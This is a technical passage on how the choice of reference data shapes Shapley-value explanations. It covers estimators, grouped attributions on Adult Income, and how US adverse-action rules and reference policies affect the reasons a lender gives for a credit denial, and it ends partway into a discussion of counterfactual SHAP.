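Kernel thinning compresses the data without changing the target by selecting real rows whose averages, for a broad class of functions, stay close to those of the whole dataset. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) applied it to five datasets and four explanation methods, including KernelSHAP, before calculating any attributions. It reduced the error by 20 to 45 percent compared with random sampling, and took less than a second to choose 128 rows from 20,000. Merrick and Taly's formula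 doesn't apply directly to these rows because they aren't independent random draws.

The improvement carried over only partly to rankings. When Hwang and colleagues used kernel thinning on Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 32 percent of pairs, down from 42.9 percent. On the two small datasets, the leading feature differed slightly more often with kernel thinning than with random rows.

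### What newer estimators improve

Most recent estimators reduce the error from sampling composites and take the references as given. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) train a simple model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict the payoff of each combination of features. They calculate this model's Shapley values exactly, then correct them using its errors on combinations it was not trained on. This makes the estimates unbiased, as Merrick and Taly's interval requires. With 40 payoff evaluations per feature, KernelSHAP's average squared error was 6.5 times the tree version's over eight datasets, and about 4.5 times on a bike-sharing dataset.

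But Witter and colleagues compared each input with one fixed reference, so their results don't measure the error from sampling references. That error was the whole problem with the hour in Merrick and Taly's forecast. For a model with five features, 32 composites already give exact Shapley values for each reference, so a better estimator can't improve them.

Other work explains and extends paired sampling, which evaluates each combination of features together with its complement, the combination of all the other features. *PolySHAP* (2026), which extends KernelSHAP's regression to interactions between features, describes this as the most effective refinement of KernelSHAP's sampling. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves why it works. Shapley values depend only on the differences between each combination's payoff and its complement's, so evaluating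 both lets the estimator discard everything else. The paper's own estimator fits only those differences and is most accurate when the budget is large.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) also uses pairs, but chooses them adaptively. After each evaluation, its program picks the pair expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the Shapley values. The program also reports that uncertainty, but only for the game it was given. The extra calculation is worthwhile when one evaluation of the payoff takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

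For models built from decision trees, sampling is often unnecessary. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes WOODELF, an algorithm that calculates exact attributions against an entire background dataset. It explained 3 million predictions against 5 million references in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the best earlier method on any hardware took 44 minutes. A later version, *WOODELF-HD* (2026), handles deeper trees. On a large fraud-detection dataset, the standard SHAP package would have needed several days even for shallow trees, because its running time grows with the number of predictions multiplied by the number of references.

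LightGBM models consist of decision trees, so an analyst could now compare the bike forecast with every hour of 2012 rather than a sample. The exact average for hour of day would still be about 3, but the analyst would no longer have a wide confidence interval as a sign that large effects had cancelled out.

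## A low income score explained by grouping the references

In the explain step of FAE, the analyst turns many single-reference attributions into something a person can read. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a third LightGBM model, trained on census records from the Adult Income dataset. The model predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year from five features: age, education, marital status, relationship (the person's place in the household, such as husband or own child) and capital gain (profit from selling assets).

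They wanted a case that resembled a credit refusal, so they sampled people with scores between 0.01 and 0.1 and picked one who had much more education than most of the others. The attributions imply that this person's score is about 0.06, compared with an average of 0.24.

### Why uniform references blame capital gain

IME, which weights every possible input equally, attributes −0.79 to capital gain and at most 0.04 in either direction to any other feature. This is a strange explanation, because the person has no capital gain, like over 90 percent of the people in the dataset. KernelSHAP, which compares the person with real people, attributes only −0.03 to capital gain.

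The difference comes from how IME draws its references. Suppose capital gains range from 0 to 100,000 dollars. A uniform draw falls below 1,000 dollars only 1% of the time and is almost never exactly zero. Nearly all the references therefore have a capital gain, usually a large one, and the model predicts high incomes for people with large gains. The references' average score is 0.82. Replacing a reference's gain with this person's zero removes most of that score, so IME attributes most of the low score to capital gain. Almost any low-scoring person without capital gains would probably get a similar explanation.

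The figure of −0.79 is correct as an explanation of why this person scores lower than imaginary people with large random gains, but nobody would ask for that explanation. Equal weights produced the symmetrical shares that Merrick and Taly preferred in the hiring example, but here they fill the reference distribution with kinds of people who hardly exist.

### Grouping the attributions

Merrick and Taly's remedy is to compare the person with real people and then sort the results:

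1. Calculate the attributions against each reference separately, which gives a list of five numbers per reference.
2. Choose a number of groups, k. Merrick and Taly used five.
3. Run k-means on the lists. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. Report each group's size, average prediction and average attributions.

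Grouping keeps every reference, unlike compressing the background data with k-means. Merrick and Taly's averaging rule implies that a group's average attributions equal those we would get by using that group as the reference distribution. The analyst has in effect replaced one broad comparison with five narrower ones. Merrick and Taly describe grouping as a middle ground, because a single group gives the overall average and one group per reference gives every individual comparison.

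| References | Share | Average score | Education | Marital status | Capital gain | Age | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible inputs (IME) | – | 0.82 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.79 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| All people (KernelSHAP) | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
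| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

More than half the references fall into group 2. They score about as low as this person, so there is almost no difference to explain, and Merrick and Taly call them irrelevant. Including them dilutes the KernelSHAP average. Without them, the attribution to marital status would be about −0.21 instead of −0.10.

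Group 3 isolates the effect of capital gain. These people score 0.99 on average, and capital gain accounts for −0.70 of the difference. Nearly all of KernelSHAP's −0.03 comes from this group, since 4.4 percent of −0.70 is −0.031. IME's output shows the same pattern but none of the others.

Marital status has the largest attribution in groups 1 and 4, which together make up 38 percent of the references. This person is probably unmarried, and most people in those groups are probably married. Education lowers the person's score by 0.15 relative to group 1 but raises it by 0.08 relative to group 4. These effects largely cancel out in education's overall average attribution of −0.01, which also obscures its attribution of −0.47 in group 5.

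### What simpler summaries would miss

Merrick and Taly also suggest showing a few representative comparisons, or checking the variance and interquartile range before relying on the mean. The interquartile range would not show the spread for capital gain. Over 90 percent of people have zero capital gain, as this person does, so capital gain gets an attribution of exactly zero in each of those comparisons. The middle half of the attributions is therefore all zeros, which makes the interquartile range zero. The standard deviation does show the spread, since the differences between the group averages alone imply that it is at least 0.14, more than four times the size of the mean.

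Merrick and Taly also suggest a few individual comparisons, which are easier to understand than an average. But five references picked at random would miss group 3 about 80 percent of the time and group 5 about 90 percent. An algorithm that picks varied examples, as SP-LIME does, should miss these groups less often.

*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) presents pairwise Shapley values, which explain a prediction by comparing it with one explicit reference. The analyst can pick the reference at random, by a general measure of similarity, or by criteria specific to the field. For a house price, the reference could be a home of similar size, location and condition that sold at about the same time. A buyer can easily follow such a comparison, but it doesn't show whether another comparable home would have given a different explanation.

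### Who is in each group?

Merrick and Taly chose five groups "arbitrarily", noting that more groups give a more precise but less concise summary. Their confidence intervals for the group averages are narrow, at most ±0.0115, but are calculated as if the groups were fixed. With four groups, k-means might have merged group 5 into a larger one, which would have removed the striking figure for education.

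A deeper problem is that the groups come from the attributions themselves. FAE is supposed to start with a contrastive question, but here the analyst calculates the attributions first and then has to work out which questions they answer. Saying that marital status explains the gap between this person and group 1 is nearly circular until someone describes group 1. The average scores aren't enough to describe the groups, because groups 1 and 5 both average 0.67 even though the largest attribution is marital status in group 1 and education in group 5.

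Group 5 is especially puzzling because education lowers the score by 0.47, even though Merrick and Taly picked this person for having a lot of education. Perhaps the people in group 5 have even more education, or perhaps the model scores certain combinations of education and age oddly. Merrick and Taly name education as a main factor in groups 1 and 5 but don't discuss how this fits with their reason for choosing the case.

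The case was interesting because someone with so much education scored so low. To explain this directly, we could choose references who share the surprising feature, as with the high-earning loan applicant. Here, they would be high scorers with the same education. None of the five groups is guaranteed to provide that comparison.

One remedy is to describe the groups afterwards with a simple decision tree. *Regional Explanations* does this in R-LOCO, a method that measures how much worse predictions become without each feature, groups data points with similar results, and gives every point its group's average. In the simplest test, the sign of one feature determined which two of four other features affected the output. A decision tree trained to predict the groups split first on that sign, so it recovered the real rule.

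Those tests also provide some evidence on how to form groups. On the simplest of three artificial models, R-LOCO found 97 percent of the features that mattered when it grouped points by importance, compared with 89 percent when it grouped them by input values. On the hardest model, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Varying the number of k-means groups from 2 to 20 made little difference on the simplest model, where R-LOCO found 96 to 98 percent of the features, but more on the second, where it found 83 to 96 percent.

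On real diabetes data, however, grouping people by their SHAP values and averaging within groups did no better than ordinary SHAP. This is only indirect evidence about FAE, because Merrick and Taly group many comparisons for one person rather than the explanations of many people.

### Grouping people before explaining them

The alternative is to first form groups that people can recognise, then calculate the attributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) did this in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, with a neural network that predicts whether someone will die within 15 years. They used k-means to sort people in a US health survey into eight groups by age and sex alone. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the whole population, age and sex had large attributions. When they compared him with older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity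 mattered much more because he was active for his age.

They recommend grouping by meaningful characteristics that people can't change. This yields a question a doctor might ask and may produce fewer unrealistic composites. They tested the attributions for older men by replacing the highest-ranked features with older men's averages, and the narrower references did much better than the general population. But the test favours the narrower references, because it measures departures from the same group that supplied them. The method also removes the grouping features from the explanation by design. That may suit a patient who wants health advice, but it would be a serious flaw in an audit for sex discrimination.

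In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) use the model's behaviour to choose the groups, but require that readable rules define them. Their method, FD-Trees, grows a decision tree that divides the data into regions with weaker interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature depends less on the value of another. It then explains each prediction using references from the same region.

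On the Adult Income data, every tree grown for a random forest split first between married and unmarried people. In the attributions, age counted against young people in both groups, but more strongly if they were married. Among older people, it counted against those who were married and in favour of those who were not. On bike-sharing data, all the trees split first on whether the day was a working day.

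Laberge and colleagues judged the regions by whether SHAP and two other explanation methods agreed more within them. Attributions are smaller in small regions, so even random splits reduce disagreement. In tests on six datasets, FD-Trees reduced it significantly more than random trees or ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to disagreements caused by dependent features. On bike-sharing data, trees with three levels of splits left 2 to 16 percent of the original disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues prefer trees because clustering often produces regions that people can't interpret, though they concede that a tree may need many regions when effects change smoothly.

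These trees don't prevent positive and negative effects from cancelling out in an average. Suppose the hour of day adds or subtracts a fixed number of rentals, whatever the weather. The hour would then have no interactions, so there would be no reason to split on it, but comparing 9 p.m. with both rush hour and the middle of the night would still average large negative and positive effects. Regional explanations can also leave out the main reason for a score. If the low scorer in the income example is unmarried, a tree that first separates married from unmarried people would compare this person only with other unmarried people. Marital status, the largest factor in the KernelSHAP explanation, would then contribute little or nothing.

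### Three hand-picked predictions

Merrick and Taly support FAE with one bike forecast, one loan refusal and one income score. They chose the loan and income cases because the predictions seemed counter-intuitive, so we can't tell how often grouping would change an ordinary explanation. Grouping doesn't always change the main reason. For the loan applicant, recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in all five groups of references, as in the overall average.

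Each model used only the five most important features, which made the explanations much easier to read. Five groups and five features give 25 attributions, while 50 features would give 250. The bike model lost little accuracy, as the share of variation it explained fell from 64 to 63 percent. For the income model, the paper reports that the error "increased" from 14.73 to 10.97 percent, so the figures may be reversed. Merrick and Taly also dropped a second temperature measure from the bike data because its correlation with the first was 0.98. Practitioners often have to explain models that contain such near-duplicates, and attributions can split credit between them in ways that are hard to interpret.

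None of the three cases has a known right answer, unlike the artificial models used to test R-LOCO. We can check that the attributions add up and that the averages hide variation, but not that five groups are the best way to describe that variation. Merrick and Taly also did not test their explanations on users. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that regional explanations take more effort to read, because readers have to understand both the regions and the model's behaviour in each. In the income example, readers would have to do this without being told who is in the groups.

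## Credit denial notices and the choice of passing applicants

A US lender that refuses an application must be ready to give the applicant specific reasons. Official guidance on choosing those reasons involves comparing the applicant with other people and allows more than one comparison group.

### What the notice must contain

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The statement must give the principal reasons, so the lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

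The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes official interpretations of it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason ("age of automobile", for example), even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

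For lenders that use credit scores, the interpretations describe two acceptable ways to select reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average over applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average over all applicants. A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either.

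The two methods can disagree. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and accepts everyone with at least 180.

| | Applicant | Average of those who narrowly passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 95 | 35 |
| Use of available credit | 50 | 75 | 25 | 70 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
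| Total | 150 | 185 | 35 | 210 | 60 |

This applicant's main problem is heavy use of available credit when compared with people who narrowly passed, but payment history when compared with all applicants, most of whom pass comfortably. The lender could list either reason first and still comply with the regulation.

A scorecard like this simply adds up its factors, so the shortfalls in the table are also Shapley values, with each group as the references. The interpretations thus offer lenders a choice between two reference distributions. (Merrick and Taly's own comparison, with everyone the lender accepted, matches neither exactly.)

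The official methods assume that each factor has its own score. Boosted trees and neural networks don't score factors separately, so a lender that uses them needs another way to divide the shortfall.

### The rules in late 2026

The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how these duties apply to AI, but the duties remain. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2022), it warned lenders that using technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" did not excuse breaking the rules. A second circular covered the use of the CFPB's sample notice forms.

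In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, through a Federal Register notice (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but it will not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them. The circulars had never bound lenders, as the CFPB explains in *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*, because they are policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can also enforce consumer finance law. Their role matters more now because the CFPB said in the same notice that it would reduce its own enforcement to what statutes require.

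Liput (2026), in the column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026 with much the same message as its 2022 circular. The 2022 circular was numbered 2022-03, so Liput may have confused the two.

The CFPB has also amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes. The new rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts special-purpose credit programs, and removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. According to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), two organisations challenged these changes in a federal court in Massachusetts in October. None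 of the three changes concerns the reasons for a refusal, and the CFPB's interpretations still include both comparison methods.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI, PYMNTS reports. The watchdog group Better Markets objects that the framework does not address fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

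### A reference in the acceptance region

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, propose a way to find reasons for a denial when a model has no separate points for each factor. Their paper, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, picks a reference from the "acceptance region", the set of inputs the model would approve, and uses the Shapley value to divide the difference between the declined applicant's prediction and the reference's. This is Merrick and Taly's single-reference game, although Nair and colleagues derive the division from first principles and then identify it as Baseline Shapley, a method of Sundararajan and Najmi. FAE also recommends comparing a refused applicant with accepted ones, but it uses a group instead of a single point.

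They prefer to divide the difference in log odds rather than in probability. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and many credit models add up their effects on the logarithm of these odds. On this scale, a rise in risk from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as a rise from 30 to 46 percent.

Their example uses a neural network with ten predictors and simulated credit-card data for 50,000 customers. The lender approves anyone whose predicted risk is at most 25 percent. The explanation compares a declined applicant, whose predicted risk is 29.4 percent, with an artificial reference applicant at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Length of credit history accounts for 59.5 percent of the difference in predicted risk, and the number of credit inquiries in the past year accounts for 31.2 percent.

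This reference is a very safe borrower, with a predicted risk of 1.6 percent. The declined applicant missed the threshold by 0.22 in log odds, but the explanation divides a gap of 3.24 among the features, more than 14 times as large. It mostly explains why this applicant is riskier than someone who would have been approved easily. Applicants who narrowly passed might also have short credit histories, and credit history would then matter much less in a comparison with them. A lender that used this reference would also have to show that its results were substantially similar to those of an official method.

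Nair and colleagues don't insist on it. They also mention medians and the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant, which would indicate the smallest change needed for approval. Their formula works for any of these, and they leave the choice to practical considerations. They reject LIME for this task because a linear model fitted around the declined applicant may approximate the credit model poorly at a distant accepted point.

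### Replacing linked fields together

Credit records often contain several measures of the same thing. In the simulated card data, three predictors measure late payment. For a second declined applicant, with a predicted risk of 86 percent, the four largest attributions are:

- accounts 30 days past due: 1.85
- total amount past due: 1.71
- length of credit history: 1.57
- accounts 60 days past due: 0.98

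A notice limited to four reasons would use three of them on late payment. Nair and colleagues therefore treat strongly correlated predictors as one player in the game and replace them all at once. Late payment then gets 4.48 and credit history 1.79. The value for late payment is slightly less than the sum of the three separate values, 4.55, because grouping changes which composites the model evaluates. A lender generally can't get a group's Shapley value by adding the values of its members.

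Grouping also prevents some impossible composites. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of revolving credit, such as credit cards, where utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Suppose a reference has a balance of 2,000 dollars and a limit of 10,000, for a utilization of 20 percent. If we replace only the balance with an applicant's 16,000 dollars, the composite has a balance above its limit but still has a utilization of 20 percent. Sudjianto and Burakov put the balance, limit and utilization in one block and always take all three from the same person.

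Blocks solve only part of the problem. A composite may still combine one person's late payments with another's credit history in a way that seldom occurs, and Sudjianto and Burakov don't check for this. The lender also can't tell from a block's attribution which field to name. If revolving credit counts against an applicant, the cause could be a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

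### Two groups of passing applicants

Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov tested how much the choice of passing applicants matters. They simulated credit-bureau records so they would know each person's true risk. Three hidden traits (financial stress, experience with credit and appetite for new credit) influence six blocks of data, and a formula turns the blocks into a probability of default. They ran the experiment five times, each time generating 300,000 new records and using 100,000 of them to train a boosted-tree model. The simulated lender declines the riskiest 20 percent.

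In each repetition they explained 400 refusals by comparing every declined applicant with 50 passing applicants. These reference applicants were all just inside the cutoff, with predicted odds of default at most about 26 percent lower than at the cutoff. Six blocks give only 64 composites per reference, so they could calculate the Shapley values exactly.

They chose the 50 references using two policies. The score-band policy picks them at random from the band. The proximity policy picks the people in the band who most resemble the applicant, measured by how often their records and the applicant's land in the same leaf of the model's decision trees. The next table shows how often each block had the largest attribution.

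| Leading reason | Score-band references | Proximity references | Score-band references, true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency (late payments) | 57% | 51% | 56% |
| Revolving credit | 26% | 33% | 23% |
| Credit seeking | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Public record | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| File age | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Installment debt | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Switching from one policy to the other changed the leading reason for 32 percent of applicants, but the first two columns look similar because many of the changes cancel out in the totals. For example, the leading reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit for 11 percent of applicants and from revolving credit to delinquency for 5 percent. Changing the reason for only about a tenth of applicants could have produced the same totals, so a lender that monitored only how often it cites each reason would miss most of the effect.

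The last column uses the same references as the first but replaces the trained model with the true formula. This change left the leading reason unchanged for 93.2 percent of applicants. In this experiment, the choice of references therefore affected the leading reason much more than the model's errors did.

That ranking may not hold for a real lender. The simulated model had plenty of data from an unchanging population, and it ranked borrowers by risk almost as well as the true formula did. A model trained on fewer loans, or before a recession, would make larger errors. Some of the 32 percent may also be due to chance, since each random draw of 50 references from a band of more than 2,000 people will differ. A new leading reason doesn't always mean a different notice, because a lender that lists four reasons may list the same ones in another order.

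### An applicant whose main reason changes

One of the declined applicants in the simulation has an account more than 90 days past due and was last late a month ago. The applicant uses 53 percent of a revolving limit of 30,809 dollars and has a credit history of over 24 years.

| | Applicant | Score-band references | Proximity references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
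| Share with an account 30 or more days past due | – | 54% | 100% |
| Average accounts 90 or more days past due | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average age of oldest account (months) | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| **Attribution to** | | | |
| Delinquency | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| File age | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment debt | | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | | −0.13 | 0.00 |
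| Total gap | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The score-band references use as much of their available credit as the applicant does, so revolving credit explains almost none of the gap. They have far fewer serious late payments than the applicant, so delinquency gets an attribution of 1.87. This is more than the whole gap because the applicant does better than the references on some other blocks.

Like the applicant, the proximity references have all paid late at some point, so the attribution to delinquency falls to 0.61. But they use only about half as much of their credit as the applicant does, with similar limits, so revolving credit becomes the main reason, with an attribution of 1.14.

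Sudjianto and Burakov selected this applicant because the shift from delinquency to revolving credit was the largest they found, so the case is not typical. The shift was milder for the other applicants who had it, about 45 in each repetition. Their utilization averaged 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for their score-band references and 38 percent for their proximity references.

For this applicant, the choice of comparison would change which reasons the notice lists, as well as their order. If the lender listed every block with a clearly positive attribution, the notice would list delinquency and file age under the first comparison, and revolving credit and delinquency under the second. The CFPB's interpretations forbid leaving out a principal reason, but whether revolving credit is one depends on which passing applicants the lender uses.

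The score-band policy follows the first official method closely. The proximity policy also uses people who narrowly passed, but only some of them. It gives nearly a third of applicants a different leading reason, so its results may not be "substantially similar" to those of the official method.

### A long credit history as a reason for refusal

File age is a strange reason to give someone who has had credit for 24 years. It appears because Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built an unusual effect into the simulation, in which people with new credit files are less risky than others when their utilization is high. Under the true formula, the attribution to file age against one reference is

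φ = (τₓ − τᵣ) · ( 0.6 − 1.7 (uₓ + uᵣ) )

where u is utilization, and τ is close to 1 for a very new file and close to 0 for one much older than four years. The subscripts x and r stand for the applicant and the reference. If both use 53 percent of their credit and the reference's file is very new, this gives (0 − 1) × (0.6 − 1.8), or about +1.2. If the reference's file is also old, it gives zero. The score-band group contains a mixture of both, and the true average is 0.46, close to the trained model's 0.40.

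The attribution is correct, but the notice would mislead. A lender may name a factor without saying how it counted, so the notice could just read "length of credit history", which almost any applicant would take to mean that the history was too short.

Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should rule out such effects. They trained their network so that, other things being equal, a longer credit history never raises the predicted risk. With that constraint, a long history can't count against an applicant when the reference's history is shorter. In their example, the constrained network did slightly better on test data than an unconstrained one. The constraint would presumably make predictions worse in the simulated bureau data, where the unusual effect is real.

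### Reasons for the score and evidence of risk

We could try to settle which comparison is right by measuring what we learn about risk from the applicant's record. Sudjianto and Burakov's measure, conditional weight of evidence, compares the odds of default before and after we learn one block of the record, given all the others. Suppose applicants with the same late payments, file age and so on have an average risk of 10 percent, and this applicant's revolving credit raises the figure to 20 percent. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81.

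For the applicant in the table, the true values are 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit. Learning about the late payments multiplies the odds of default by about seven, and learning about the revolving credit nearly triples them. The first notice would have omitted one of these two factors.

Even so, Sudjianto and Burakov warn against using this measure to select reasons. A notice has to explain the score that the lender's model produced, whereas the measure describes how default relates to the record in the population. Its values also don't add up to a total. If a record contains two identical indicators of late payment, neither adds anything once we know the other, so both get zero even if late payment is the applicant's only problem. If we average over all the orders in which we could learn the blocks, the values do add up to the total, and they are Shapley values with a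 conditional payoff. For this applicant, the averaged values are 1.96 for delinquency and 0.71 for revolving credit.

A lender has to estimate the true risks. The best method in the simulation had a typical error of 0.17 for revolving credit, where the true values had a standard deviation of 0.51 across applicants. For installment debt, the error was about as large as the variation across applicants. The measure could still be used to check a notice. If an explanation omits a block that carries strong evidence of default, someone should ask whether the omission is due to the references.

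### Putting the reference policy on record

Both explanations of this applicant's refusal are exact. They use the same model and formula, and each accounts for a gap of about 1.75. An auditor who recalculated the Shapley values and checked that they added up would approve both, although the explanations give different main reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov likewise note that a correct sum shows that an attribution accounts for the chosen contrast, but not that the lender chose an appropriate one.

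An auditor therefore needs the reference policy as well as the model, because whoever selects the references can influence which features appear to matter. The record should show which population the references come from, how close to the cutoff they must be, how many the lender uses and how it picks them. It should also show how the lender groups linked fields, since grouping can change which reasons are listed. If the lender draws references at random, the auditor needs the references themselves or the seed that produced them.

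The policy also has to be tied to a version of the model, because lenders periodically recalibrate their models by rescaling the scores to match observed default rates. If the references stay the same, a simple rescaling multiplies every attribution by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. But rescaling can change which people fall within a band of fixed width, so the leading reason can change even though the model ranks all applicants as before.

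An auditor with access to the model can also repeat Sudjianto and Burakov's test on a sample of real refusals. The auditor could use the two comparisons in the CFPB's interpretations, since the lender could have chosen either. If nearly all applicants get the same reasons under both, the choice hardly matters for that lender. If a third of the leading reasons change, the lender should have to explain its choice, and the auditor can look first at the applicants whose reasons changed.

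## References chosen to show a rejected applicant what to change

A rejected applicant may want to know what she could change to get accepted, which is a different question from why the model scored her as it did. A counterfactual explanation gives her an altered version of her record that the model would accept, such as the same application with one new account instead of six. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) uses the term "recourse" only for a counterfactual that the person could actually reach, is close to her current record, and changes few features.

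A single counterfactual shows only one route to approval, which may not suit the applicant, and a list of fifty is hard to digest. Attributions condense many comparisons into a few numbers, but they aren't recommendations. Two papers from 2022 try to combine counterfactuals and attributions by using the counterfactuals as references.

### Reasons that lead nowhere

The moving company example shows how little an attribution can reveal about what a rejected applicant should change. Suppose we compare a woman who can't lift with a hired man who lifts well. Under f_both, which hires only men who lift well, changing either of his features to hers is enough to lose the job, so her sex and her lifting each get −0.5. If the rule instead hires anyone who is male *or* lifts well, the man loses the job only once both features have changed, and each again gets −0.5. Learning to lift would get her the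 job under the second rule but not the first, even though the attributions are the same.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often lenders' explanations would have this defect. They trained models on three credit datasets and explained each refusal by listing the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Then they checked whether changing any one listed feature, within the limits of what people can change, would have led to approval. These are the results for logistic regression:

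| Dataset | Refused people who could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP lists that name such a feature | LIME lists that name such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

On HELOC, 77.3 percent of SHAP's lists named no feature that the applicant could have changed alone to get approved. This overstates SHAP's failure, because 59 percent of the refused applicants had no such feature. Most of these would have had to change several features at once, and the rest (22.2 percent of all refusals) could do nothing to get approved. Among applicants who did have such a feature, SHAP named one for slightly more than half on HELOC and for none on German Credit. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, raised the share of HELOC lists that named a sufficient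 feature only from 22.7 to 29.7 percent.

### Counterfactual SHAP

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Find a set of counterfactuals for the applicant, for example the accepted people whose records most resemble hers.
2. Use them as the references and compute Shapley values with the marginal payoff.
3. For each feature, state whether the references' average is higher or lower than her own value.

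The second step uses Merrick and Taly's general game, but the distribution of the reference R now depends on the applicant x and the model. The third step gives what Albini and colleagues call the derived trend:

τᵢ = sign( E[Rᵢ] − xᵢ )

It is +1 if she should raise feature i to become more like the references, −1 if she should lower it, and 0 if the references' average for that feature equals her value.

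We can try this on the earlier applicant with a 28 percent risk of default. Suppose the lender accepts anyone with a risk of at most 10 percent, and the two accepted borrowers most similar to this applicant both earn $40,000 and have one new account. One has a debt ratio of 35 percent and a risk of 10 percent, and the other has a debt ratio of 20 percent and a risk of 7 percent.

| | Applicant | Average of the two neighbours | Attribution | Direction | Attribution against the better-paid borrower |
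|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | none | 8 |
| New accounts | 6 | 1 | 16.5 | lower | 11 |
| Debt ratio | 35% | 27.5% | 3 | lower | 5 |

Income drops out of the explanation because people with her pay do get loans. Her new accounts become by far the largest reason, and she would be approved if she had one instead of six. But even with well-chosen references, changing the second item on the list would not be enough by itself, because lowering only her debt ratio to 20 percent would still leave her risk at 19 percent.

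Albini and colleagues designed the method because they think a single group of accepted people is too distant a contrast for many applicants. Some people in the group have far better scores, and others have similar scores but differ from the applicant in almost every other respect. Comparing a customer who has new accounts and no mortgage with home-owners who have had accounts for decades tells her little about what to do next. She wants to know why the lender treated her differently from accepted people like her, not from accepted people in general. Merrick and Taly's loan example and the Wells Fargo example both have this fault. If the references are accepted people like her who scored near the approval threshold, the attributions add up to roughly how far her score falls short.

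The derived trend adds information missing from a Shapley value, but one direction per feature is sometimes too simple. In a model that Cheon and colleagues trained on Give Me Some Credit, an applicant using 99 percent of their available credit would be approved if they used 66 or 50 percent, but not 55 percent. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would be approved only if that income fell by at least 581.

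### A test with simulated applicants

To compare sets of references, Albini and colleagues imagine a person who follows the explanation and measure how far she has to go:

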